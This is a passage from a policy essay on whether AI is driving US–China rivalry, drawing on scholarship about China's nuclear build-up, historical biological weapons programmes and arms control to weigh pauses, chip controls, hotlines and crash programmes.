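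Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that American weapons are the main reason for China's nuclear build-up. American forces improved gradually, and China did not rush to build when President Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983 or when the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Missiles that can manoeuvre or approach from an unexpected direction would also counter missile defences better than silos do. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up and still do not understand its military purpose. If American weapons had caused the build-up, Beijing could also have said so and put pressure on Washington, but Chinese state media instead dismissed the silos as windmills.

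Zhao attributes China's nuclear build-up mainly to politics. Chinese leaders since Mao have thought that nuclear weapons make other countries take China seriously, and in 2016 Xi called them a pillar of its great-power status. Xi expected relations with Washington to worsen and ordered a larger force, then sped up the work when they did. According to Zhao, Xi acted from both ambition and insecurity, and hoped that a stronger China could make the United States accept its political system and coexist with it peacefully. Tension over Taiwan has also made China's armed forces more interested in weapons that could help them control how a war escalates.

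Zhao's points about missile defence are stronger than those about a disarming first strike. Zhao accepts that large numbers of silos may help against such a strike. An enemy that could not tell which silos held missiles would have to aim at all of them. Beijing's denials are also weak evidence, since governments often hide military programmes whatever the reason for them. But fear for its second-strike force does not explain everything China is doing. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb. Such weapons are no more likely to survive an attack than larger ones, but they might be useful in a regional war.

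The two accounts also overlap considerably. Fravel and colleagues describe an intensifying rivalry with the United States, and Zhao thinks Xi sees the United States as a threat to China's political system. They disagree mostly about whether particular American weapons or the general state of relations did more to cause the build-up.

Neither account attributes much to AI. Zhao mentions American intelligence and surveillance, but treats military technology as a secondary cause. The abstract by Fravel and colleagues lists missile defences, conventional weapons and low-yield nuclear weapons, but not AI. Bracken went furthest in 2020, suggesting that an American forecast that China would double its nuclear forces "may reflect" Beijing's understanding of AI-directed search. Bracken gave no evidence for this from Chinese decision-makers. Bracken's 2026 article is mainly a forecast that AI will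 "unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces and strategy".

According to China Brief, some Chinese analysts argue that American use of AI in nuclear command systems threatens China's ability to retaliate and requires a stronger Chinese deterrent. But Zhao reports that Xi has pushed China's traditional nuclear experts aside, so their published worries may be weak evidence of why the leadership acted.

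China's choice of weapons is not clear evidence that AI is driving its nuclear buildup either. If Beijing thought AI was about to expose its mobile launchers, it would have reason to rely more on silos. It has built hundreds of silos, but it has also enlarged its mobile force. Warhead production slowed in 2024 while AI was improving quickly, although production takes years to adjust to a new concern. AI has probably been a minor cause of the buildup so far, adding to older worries about American sensors, precise missiles and missile defences.

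### Would countermeasures preserve deterrence?

James Fearon argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that even AGI would be unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. An attacker would need to either destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all the remaining missiles. It would have to find submarines, vehicles, aircraft and hidden stores at the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation that nobody could rehearse.

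An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all, assuming the attempts were independent. Against 400 launchers, the chance would be about 2 percent. Fearon thinks a state that can destroy even some of an attacker's cities is very dangerous to invade.

The threatened state could also respond, Fearon writes, by using decoys, moving forces at random, or cutting command systems off from outside networks so that hackers cannot reach them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could deliver bombs in other ways, such as by underwater drone or by smuggling them into the enemy's country in advance. Even if AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not follow them. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who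 argues that combining so much uncertain information from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

Some Chinese experts reach similar conclusions about current technology. They point out that drones with conventional explosives cannot break open hardened silos and that mountains and caves help hide mobile launchers.

Fearon argues persuasively that deterrence would survive, but does not show that AI would leave nuclear competition unchanged. Most of these countermeasures are themselves part of a build-up. Fearon accepts that if AI weakened existing second-strike forces, states would compete to restore them, and that this would be costly and could be dangerous. For example, a state that smuggled nuclear bombs into a rival's cities would preserve its deterrent, but the rival would probably feel more threatened if it found out.

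Fear can also lead states to build weapons when AI has changed very little. Karl Mueller warned that a leader might attack because of a mistaken belief about a rival, and such a belief could also lead a state to build weapons. These beliefs are hard to correct because, as Bracken noted in 2020, a satellite picture of a data centre does not show how well the software inside can find launchers. The software's owner has little reason to reveal how good it is, and a rival would find it hard to believe an assurance that it does not work.

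Fearon and Bracken could therefore both be right. Countermeasures might keep a successful first strike infeasible for decades while both sides spend heavily on sensors, decoys and missiles. Smaller nuclear powers such as Pakistan and North Korea would be in more danger, because they have fewer weapons and less money for countermeasures. Bracken thought they would most likely respond by deploying more missiles.

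### Arms control in 2026

Governments now have fewer ways to slow such a build-up. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Researchers also lost their best source of official data, the numbers of deployed weapons that the two countries declared under the treaty. AI had little to do with the failure to extend New START. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China's was growing.

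Three months later, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed statement. France had announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal. In July China fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, its first test of that type of missile at full range.

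American missile defence plans could add to the pressure on China. In January 2025 President Trump announced an expanded system that he later named Golden Dome. If Beijing expected it to stop half of the missiles that survived an attack, China would need twice as many to survive, as in the launcher example. China could build more missiles even if the system turned out to be less effective than that, because its planners have to decide what to build years before they know how well it works. AI might help such a system tell warheads from decoys, but most of the threat would come from the sensors and interceptors.

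American officials are also thinking more about limited nuclear war. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a war between great powers. Fravel and colleagues found Chinese strategists worrying about something close to this several years earlier. Supporters of nuclear weapons in the United States are using China's new missiles to argue for a stronger American response, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Each country's nuclear preparations can prompt the other's without much help from AI.

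Governments have made more progress on keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as part of a growing international consensus. The United Nations General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. But no nuclear power has formally committed to keeping AI out of launch decisions. China's wording has also become vaguer. Saalman notes that the country's November 2025 arms control paper called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" without singling out nuclear ones.

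Promises of human control also leave many uses of AI unrestricted. A president might make the final decision while relying on AI to detect an attack, judge whether it was real and recommend a response. The promises may reduce the risk of accidental war, but they do not limit the use of AI to find submarines and mobile launchers, which is the use most likely to make states build more weapons.

Perry World House is more hopeful about wider agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could remain useful for years even if AI changes every few months. An agreement to limit tracking would still be very hard to verify, because the satellites and software that can track missile launchers can also track fishing fleets and storms.

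## Could AI start a biological arms race?

Biological weapons are a good test of technological determinism, the idea that technology itself drives political events. Biologists learned to move genes between organisms in the 1970s, to read whole genomes in the 1990s and to edit genes cheaply in the 2010s. If new capabilities were enough to make governments want new weapons, more states should have biological weapons programmes now than fifty years ago.

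State biological weapons programmes seem to have become less common since the late 1970s, when the number active at once peaked at ten. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen states that have run organised programmes since the beginning of the twentieth century. The US government now says Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and has suspicions about Iran and China. The number of states has also grown a lot, so the share with a programme has fallen even faster. The shares below assume about 65, 150 and 195 independent states.

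| Period | States with programmes | Rough share of all states |
|---|---|---|
| Between the world wars | 7 | 11 percent |
| Late 1970s | 10 | 7 percent |
| 2025, Russia and North Korea only | 2 | 1 percent |
| 2025, including Iran and China | 4 | 2 percent |

Cross and Carus conclude that the ability to make biological weapons is not leading states to seek them, and that a biological arms race is highly unlikely. But the number of programmes is a poor measure of the total effort. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon, while the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands. The number of staff worldwide probably peaked in the 1970s or 1980s, soon after genetic engineering was invented. Advances in biology have not made more states want these weapons, but they may have encouraged the Soviet Union, which already wanted them.

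### Why most states lost interest

Cross and Carus think a government's decision about biological weapons depends most on how useful it expects them to be, but also on whether influential scientists or officials promote them and whether the government feels threatened at home or abroad. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. Smaller attempts elsewhere achieved little or nothing. An epidemic could also spread back to the country that started it, a danger that Covid-19 made more vivid. Britain, France and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

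Scientific advisers did much to start the early programmes, often with only a vague idea of what an army would do with the results, so some programmes had to find a military purpose after they had begun. Fear of a rival mattered too, though perhaps less than governments claimed. The Allies wanted to be able to retaliate if Germany used biological weapons, but they overestimated the German programme, and Hitler had forbidden offensive work. According to Cross and Carus, American officials used weak intelligence about Germany to justify a programme more than they reacted to it.

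Politics also helped to end programmes, even as biology became more powerful. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes had ended by the 1990s, largely because the regimes changed.

Other scholars attribute the small number of biological weapons programmes to a moral taboo. Cross and Carus reply that states readily ban weapons they consider useless, and that the number of programmes has not risen even though the norm against them has come under strain. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict few programmes. If states abstain mainly because the weapons are useless, AI could revive interest by making them more useful, though a taboo might survive such a change.

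### How many programmes could be hidden?

Today's count is less reliable than the count for the 1970s, because historians have had decades to find the older programmes. Only Egypt and the United States ever disclosed a biological weapons programme while it was running. The West learned the full size of the Soviet programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Someone counting in 1978 would probably have found fewer than ten programmes, and a historian in 2060 may find more than four for 2025. At least six more states would need secret programmes now to match the old peak. This is possible, but there is no public evidence of it.

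The current figure also depends heavily on one government's judgement. Cross and Carus take it from the annual arms control compliance report that the U.S. State Department (2025) published in April, although they describe how often intelligence on biological weapons has been wrong. The list of countries can change for reasons unrelated to what those countries do. *New Language in the 2019 report* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019) shows that the 2018 edition profiled only Russia on biological weapons and the 2019 edition added others. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, complained in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that an edition from Trump's first term offered little evidence.

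US suspicions about all four countries in the 2025 report are older than modern AI. The US government was already reporting Soviet breaches of the biological weapons treaty to Congress in January 1984, has listed concerns about China and Iran since 1993, and thinks North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

The report also says that China "probably is capable of" using publicly available AI tools for work with possible weapons applications. The same is true of many countries with good laboratories. The Washington Times (2025), however, said that China's military "is using" AI in such research. A British laboratory with the same tools would presumably not have alarmed Washington, which again fits Wendt's view that politics determines whose technology looks dangerous.

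### The Soviet expansion after 1972

The hardest case for Cross and Carus is the Soviet Union. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or possessing these weapons. At about the same time, it greatly expanded a programme that had begun in the 1920s. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under civilian cover. A new technology, ambitious scientists and suspicion of the United States all seem to have contributed to the expansion.

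*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet leaders wanted to use genetic engineering to make weapons better suited to war than anything found in nature. Soviet biology was well behind Western biology, and scientists who wanted to catch up decided to "play the military card", promising new weapons to get money for a field they also valued for its own sake. American AI companies have used the Chinese threat in much the same way.

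The United States had meanwhile fed Soviet suspicions with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have reinforced the false belief in Moscow that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which covers the same history, reports that Soviet officials also appear to have increased production of at least one weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so.

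Technology alone can't explain the expansion, because the United States was ahead in genetic engineering and had just given up biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the programme applied the new techniques to the same purposes as before, and that nearly all its lines of research continued earlier ones. Genetic engineering probably did affect the size of the programme, since it gave the scientists something to promise, but that promise would have mattered little to a government without enemies. The case therefore looks like an old rivalry that a new technology and a scientific lobby made more dangerous.

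This account may overstate the scientists' influence. The documents on the decision are still secret, and most of what historians know comes from people in the civilian branch, who, as Zilinskas points out, lacked the clearances to follow decisions at the top. They would have known much more about what scientists asked for than about why the Politburo agreed.

The Soviet expansion did not lead to a race either. Secrecy was part of the reason at first, because Washington greatly underestimated the programme and so had less to react to. But the United States did not restart its own offensive programme even after the defectors described the Soviet one, which supports Cross and Carus's claim that states rarely see biological weapons as a good response to an enemy's.

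President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, after the Cold War. The US State Department believes Russia absorbed the programme instead of dismantling it, and says Russia is now modernising some of the old facilities. If so, the programme outlasted the rivalry that had been its main justification, probably because the institutes and their staff were still there. Russia denies having an offensive programme.

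### What AI might change

Cross and Carus accept that capabilities can influence what governments want, so their argument allows that AI could too. If biological weapons have been unpopular mainly because they are unreliable and hard to control, AI that reduced those problems would weaken the main reason for restraint.

Cross and Carus answer that AI's effect is so far untested. They quote University of Cambridge researchers who think AI could help most with design, but who add that developers would still have to test their work in the physical world. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that AI has already transformed biological weapons, but it does not show that AI won't do so later. AI has also improved a great deal since Cross and Carus published their article in October 2025. In July 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarised an article by Matt Field in the *Bulletin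 of the Atomic Scientists*, which found that anyone hoping to develop a biological weapon with AI still faced plenty of hurdles. One expert told Field that, without intervention, the situation was likely to be "much more risky" within a year.

Field was writing about terrorists, for whom a lower technical barrier could matter a great deal. It matters less for major powers, which have had the necessary laboratories and experts for decades and have mostly chosen not to use them to make biological weapons. AI would change this only if it led a government to believe that such weapons could achieve a goal it could not reach more safely in another way. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Cross and Carus worry more about assassination and sabotage, where a government might value a weapon that is hard to trace. Such secret uses are unlikely to start an arms race because rivals may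 never learn of them.

AI could also contribute to a race by making governments more afraid of each other. Scientists who develop vaccines have to study dangerous diseases, and outsiders may mistake this for weapons research. The State Department says it has trouble distinguishing some of Iran's permitted health research from work that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids. The treaty has 189 members but no binding inspection system, so accusations can continue for years.

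These accusations already involve AI. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the West of using AI and synthetic biology to speed up the development of pathogens at more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he gave no documentary evidence. In June the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US intelligence chief, released documents on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* points out that the laboratories in Ukraine had never been secret and belonged to a programme to secure dangerous pathogens, but Russian propaganda networks quickly promoted the release. In September a Russian deputy foreign minister treated the lack of an American or Ukrainian reply as proof that neither country could dispute Russia's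 facts, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*.

Cross and Carus find no evidence that Russian accusations have led any country to start a biological weapons programme. That is somewhat reassuring, although a government that started one would hide it. But false beliefs about American research seem to have enlarged the existing Soviet programme, and exaggerated fears about AI could do the same in Russia or North Korea, even if no new country starts a programme.

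Chemical weapons are a reason not to rely too much on the argument from usefulness. They have killed thousands of people since 1993, even though a treaty bans them and most experts see little military value in them (Erath (2026), *Time To Fund the OPCW*). In 2022 the State Department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to meet their commitments under that treaty (Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022), *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). A weapon of little use against a well-equipped army can still appeal to a government that wants to terrorise civilians or kill an opponent. States have used chemical weapons for more than a century, and there is no good evidence that AI has made states more interested in them.

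### Is AI more like nuclear or biological weapons?

Nuclear rivals can respond to each other partly because they can roughly count each other's warheads and detect each other's tests. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that an American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 2026 that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020. The official cited signals from a monitoring station in Kazakhstan. China denied the test, but the two governments at least had a measurement they could both discuss.

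States rarely keep stockpiles of biological weapons, so a rival has no number to match. Even the existence of a programme can be uncertain. Much is known about Taiwan's past nuclear weapons programme, for example, but almost nothing about the biological one it may have had in the same period.

A deterrent also works only if the enemy knows about it, but states with biological weapons nearly always hide them. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use chemical and biological weapons if an enemy used them first. Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin's civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, because the Soviet Union wanted people to think that only capitalist states had such weapons.

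| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals count them? | Roughly | No | Chips and data centres, but not their uses |
| Do states show them off? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do most major powers think they need them? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much do they overlap with civilian work? | Partly | Almost completely | Almost completely |
| Does a treaty ban them? | For most states | For nearly all states | No |

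AI is about as hard to inspect as biology, but governments seek it as openly as some of them seek nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus attribute the lack of a biological arms race to the weapons' limited usefulness and bad reputation, and neither applies to AI. The biological record is therefore good evidence that a dangerous capability need not start an arms race, but it gives little reason to expect restraint with AI.

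AI would look more like biological weapons if governments came to believe that, like an epidemic, it could escape their control and harm them as much as their enemies. The models by Roussel and colleagues suggest that states with this belief might stop racing out of self-interest. The US government does not yet seem to believe this strongly enough to stop, since Trump rejected the slowdown that AI executives called for in September 2026.

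## What each answer implies for policy

Each of the four explanations for AI and great-power rivalry suggests an obvious lever, meaning the thing a government would try to change.

| If the main cause is | The obvious lever is | For example | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Limits on the technology | A pause that inspectors can check | States can cheat without anyone noticing |
| Rivalry | Diplomacy or stronger deterrence | Talks about Taiwan, or more forces to defend it | The government misreads its rival's motives |
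| Companies and officials | Lobbying, procurement and disclosure rules | Independent checks on claims about China | The threat is real anyway |
| A feedback loop | Whichever link is easiest to weaken | A promise to discuss cyberattacks before retaliating | The loop was weak to begin with |

### Matching levers to causes

Limits on technology make the most sense if AI could turn states that tolerate each other into rivals. Rendall and colleagues review proposals including a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI and a single international project modelled on 1946 American plans for controlling atomic energy. They doubt that restrictions could last indefinitely, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

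Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, proposes restricting the uses of these technologies that are most likely to lead to nuclear war, without limiting their development. One such proposal would keep American, Russian and Chinese satellites at least 700 kilometres from each other's high-altitude satellites, some of which give warning of a nuclear attack. Radar and telescopes can track satellites, but similar limits on AI would be harder to check.

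Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote *Dual Use Deception*, suggest a way around this problem in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree on watermarks, separate hardware or other standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. Such standards could prevent honest mistakes, but a government that wanted to cheat could still run military software on civilian machines.

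If rivalry drives AI, limits on AI may only push the contest into another technology. Péczeli points out that after the naval powers limited battleships and aircraft carriers at the Washington conference of 1921–22, they began competing over smaller ships. The remedy would then have to be political, which might mean settling disputes with the rival or, as Kroenig recommends, staying ahead of it.

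If companies and officials drive both AI and the rivalry, a government should start with rules for its own companies and officials. American lobbyists already have to report which issues they work on, and the House of Representatives makes outside witnesses disclose related federal contracts. Neither rule requires anyone to check whether a claim about China is true. When the head of Scale AI gave a House subcommittee a figure for China's AI spending, the members could have asked an agency with no financial stake to check it. The Pentagon could also keep the officials who assess a threat separate from those who buy weapons to meet it. Such rules would cost little and would be useful even if the threat is real. But an independent estimate might be as alarming as the lobbyist's, and the rules would not settle the dispute over Taiwan.

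In a feedback loop, a government can weaken any link, including one that had nothing to do with how the rivalry began. Suppose each of three links passes on 90 percent of a shock, so that about 73 percent of it returns after each trip around the loop. Repeated trips would multiply the original shock by about 3.7. Halving the strength of any one link would reduce this multiple to about 1.6. If each link passes on only half, as in the earlier example, halving one would reduce the multiple from 1.14 to 1.07, which may not be worth the effort.

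### Is the rival afraid or ambitious?

Even if Washington knew that rivalry was driving Chinese AI, whether it should reassure Beijing or press harder would still depend on why Beijing competes. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two models. In the spiral model, a rival arms mainly from fear, so pressure makes it arm more and reassurance can work. In the deterrence model, a rival arms mainly from ambition, so restraint encourages it to push further. Jervis thinks people who argue over the two models disagree mostly about what the rival wants, not about theory.

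The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explain how each process unfolds. In a spiral, one state punishes another, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first decides the punishment was too mild and increases it. In the deterrence model, one state makes a concession, expecting goodwill, but the other concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other may not believe it and may go too far.

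American chip controls could be too tight or too loose, depending on Beijing's motives. If Beijing is mainly afraid, tighter controls could look like an attempt to keep China weak. Beijing might respond with subsidies and retaliation, which Washington would then take as proof of ambition. If Beijing is mainly ambitious, looser controls might teach it that threatening American companies gets results.

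Several signs may help show whether pressure or conciliation is safer. Pressure is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state will take any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely thinks of itself as a victim, as Germany did under Wilhelm II. It also matters whether a rival's demands are legitimate and whether the rival believes they are. Concessions are riskier if the rival is strong, because a strong rival is more likely to think its threats produced them. They are also riskier if they give the rival resources it could use to take more.

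These signs conflict in China's case. Beijing regards its claim to Taiwan and its wish for advanced technology as legitimate, so pressure is more likely to provoke it. But concessions are also riskier because China is strong. The sign about resources is probably the most useful here, because it helps a government choose what to concede. China could use advanced chips to strengthen its position in a later dispute. It would gain much less power from an incident hotline, so Washington could offer one fairly safely even if it was wrong about Beijing's motives.

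Governments often apply the wrong model because, as the political science site Good Authority explains, they can seldom be sure what an opponent wants. Jervis cites a historian's remark that, during an Anglo-Russian crisis of the 1870s, even the most anti-Russian British minister would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the Russians had known the British were reading the telegrams, they could have used them to deceive.

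Rising hostility does not show that fear is the cause. American and Japanese threats escalated through the 1930s until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thinks the escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States was willing to fight to stop it. The restrictions Washington and Beijing have imposed on each other are similarly consistent with both models.

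Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know they are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too. As American troops advanced towards China's border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China then entered the war, and American leaders concluded that it must have been hostile all along. People also notice threats more than cooperation. American leaders drew few conclusions from Moscow's agreement in 1955 to the treaty that restored Austria's independence. These biases give Washington good reason to question its first impression of Chinese aggression, but not to assume that Beijing is merely afraid. In the 1930s British officials thought German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, and they were disastrously wrong.

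A rival can also be both afraid and ambitious. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that Jervis's two models leave out such states. China may be one of them, if Zhao is right that both motives led Xi to enlarge China's nuclear forces. Pressure alone could then increase Beijing's fear, while reassurance alone could encourage its ambition. Jervis recommends combining credible threats with credible promises, though he admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how. The United States might, for example, strengthen Taiwan's defences while avoiding weapons that threaten China's nuclear launchers. This would be difficult, because many of the sensors and missiles that could defend Taiwan could also be used against those launchers.

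### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray's objection to arms control applies to any attempt to limit AI by agreement. Gray argues that the more states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in serious limits on their weapons, which he calls the Arms Control Paradox. Sibylle Bauer summarises the view as saying that arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can get it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) similarly argues that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they oppose the kind of stability the United States wants to preserve.

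But rival states can still cooperate when they fear the same outcome. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, limits on nuclear arsenals in 1972 and a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) attributes these agreements to their leaders' realisation that a nuclear war would destroy both countries. Jervis argues more generally in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that hostile states almost always share some important military interests, because both can lose a war. Even Britain and Germany refrained from using poison gas against each other in the Second World War.

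Some of Klare's examples are better than others. The superpowers were still bitter enemies when they set up the hotline, but it did not limit any weapons. The 1972 agreements came when relations were already improving, and they left both sides free to deploy MIRVs. The 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles, but Jervis attributes the arms control successes of those years mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union, which is close to Gray's view. Under the Washington naval treaty, rivals limited their most prestigious ships without becoming friends, but tight budgets had already slowed their shipbuilding.

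Gray's paradox is therefore convincing about agreements that require trust but too pessimistic about those that require only shared fear. Hostility makes states trust each other less, but it also makes war more likely and so gives them more reason to want safeguards. An agreement can be useful even if the rivalry continues. For AI, the shared fear might be of an attack on nuclear command systems or of losing control of superintelligence, but both governments would have to feel it strongly.

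### Deciding without knowing the rival's motives

Richard Perle, later a senior defence official under President Reagan, argued that the United States should arm if it was unsure about Soviet intentions. The United States would need the weapons if the Soviet Union was aggressive, and would only have wasted some money if it was not. In the spiral model, however, arming could frighten a peaceful rival and make it dangerous.

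In this example, a government must either restrain its AI programme or press on, without knowing whether its rival is building AI in reaction to that programme or would build it anyway. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for the government.

| | The rival is reacting | The rival would build anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 10 | −6 |
| **Pressing on** | 2 | 0 |

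Let p be the chance that the rival is reacting. On average, restraint is worth 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6, while pressing on is worth 2p. Restraint is better when 14p > 6, or when p is above about 43 percent. A government that puts p at 45 percent should therefore hold back, even though it thinks the rival would probably build anyway.

Now suppose inspectors could catch the rival building early enough for the government to resume work before it fell far behind. If this cuts the loss from −6 to −1, restraint is worth 11p − 1 and is better when p is above about 11 percent. Good verification can thus make restraint sensible even for a government that is fairly sure its rival is ambitious, but such verification does not yet exist for AI.

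Perle's argument amounts to changing one number in the table. If pressing on against a reacting rival only wastes a little money, it might be worth 9 instead of 2. Without verification, restraint is then better only when p is above about 86 percent. Someone who thinks an unnecessary race could end in a war or a loss of control might use −10, which lowers the threshold to about 23 percent. People who agree about China's motives can therefore disagree about what to do because they differ over how much harm a needless race would cause.

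The government might also try to find out which kind of rival it has. If p is 43 percent, holding back and pressing on are each worth about 0.9 on average. A government that knew the answer before choosing would hold back against a reacting rival and press on against an ambitious one, and would average 4.3. A small, reversible test could therefore be valuable. For example, the government could delay one military AI project for six months and see whether the rival does the same. The result would not be certain, because an ambitious rival could delay a project too until the test was over.

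### Measures that help whatever the cause

One could object that the cause of the rivalry does not matter for policy, because some measures help whatever the cause is. One example is a hotline for AI incidents. If an AI system attacked a power grid by mistake, both governments would want the mistake explained quickly, whether they had become rivals because of AI, Taiwan or lobbying. Another example is human control of nuclear launches, since no government wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

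Klare and Péczeli both suggest that nuclear powers promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Inspectors could not verify compliance in the usual way, but a state that found an intruder in its own systems could retaliate. Klare would begin with meetings between scientists and former officials, followed by government talks, voluntary restraint and eventually binding agreements. None of these steps requires the two sides to agree about who or what started the rivalry.

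Safety research arguably belongs on the list too. Rendall and colleagues argue that Washington should share it because no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. One country could start sharing alone, and others would probably adopt methods that worked. But a method that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful to an army, so some results may be riskier to share than others.

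These measures can have side effects. Jervis warns that leaders who believed they could manage any crisis safely might be more willing to start one. Péczeli notes that after the Washington naval treaty, Britain and the United States hoped for further agreements and did not build all the ships the treaty allowed, which left them less able to deter Japan in the 1930s. Neither problem is a good reason to do without a hotline, since governments are far from feeling too safe about AI.

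The objection is right about precautions that require little sacrifice, which governments can adopt without first determining what causes the rivalry. But these precautions do little to slow the competition itself. The measures that would affect it most require large sacrifices, and they can do good if one view is correct and harm if another is.

### Pauses, chip controls and crash programmes

A mutual pause in developing the most advanced AI is most attractive if AI drives the rivalry, because it would hold back the technology that makes each side afraid. If an ambitious rival drives the contest, the pause needs much stronger verification, and a pause by one side alone could give the other the lead. If companies are the main cause, a government might find that its rival was never racing and that pausing did little to weaken its own security. If AI and the rivalry reinforce each other, a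 pause could give the two governments time to calm down, but the competition would probably resume if they did nothing about their other disputes.

Chip controls are more attractive if China is ambitious, because they deny it a resource that would add to its power. If China is mainly afraid, the controls give it another reason to build its own chips and distrust the United States. If AI drives the rivalry, limits on both countries' chips could be part of a pause, since chips are easier to count than algorithms, but limits on China alone would probably make Beijing more afraid of falling behind. Péczeli points out that the United States is ahead in making advanced chips, while China has shown that it can expand its nuclear forces quickly. Each side therefore has something the other might want to limit, which could leave room for a bargain.

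If companies are driving the race, officials should be suspicious of industry advice on chip controls, whether it comes from Nvidia or from AI developers such as Anthropic.

The answer matters most for deciding whether to launch a crash programme, such as the Manhattan Project-style effort that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. An American programme might be necessary if China were already building superintelligence as fast as it could and meant to use it for conquest. But if China is not racing, the programme could start a race. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would also give the United States time to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes Washington would use the time for safety, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

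The country would also have to protect such a programme from attack. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a government might not be able to tell who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination, so threats of retaliation might not deter them.

A crash programme would also be harder to undo than the other measures. A government can end a pause or lift chip controls if it has misjudged its rival, though it may lose some ground. If the United States cancelled a crash programme after China had started its own in response, Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe that the work had stopped. The United States should therefore want strong evidence that China is building superintelligence for its own reasons before starting a crash programme, and the public evidence so far suggests otherwise.

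## What chip controls and talks have shown so far

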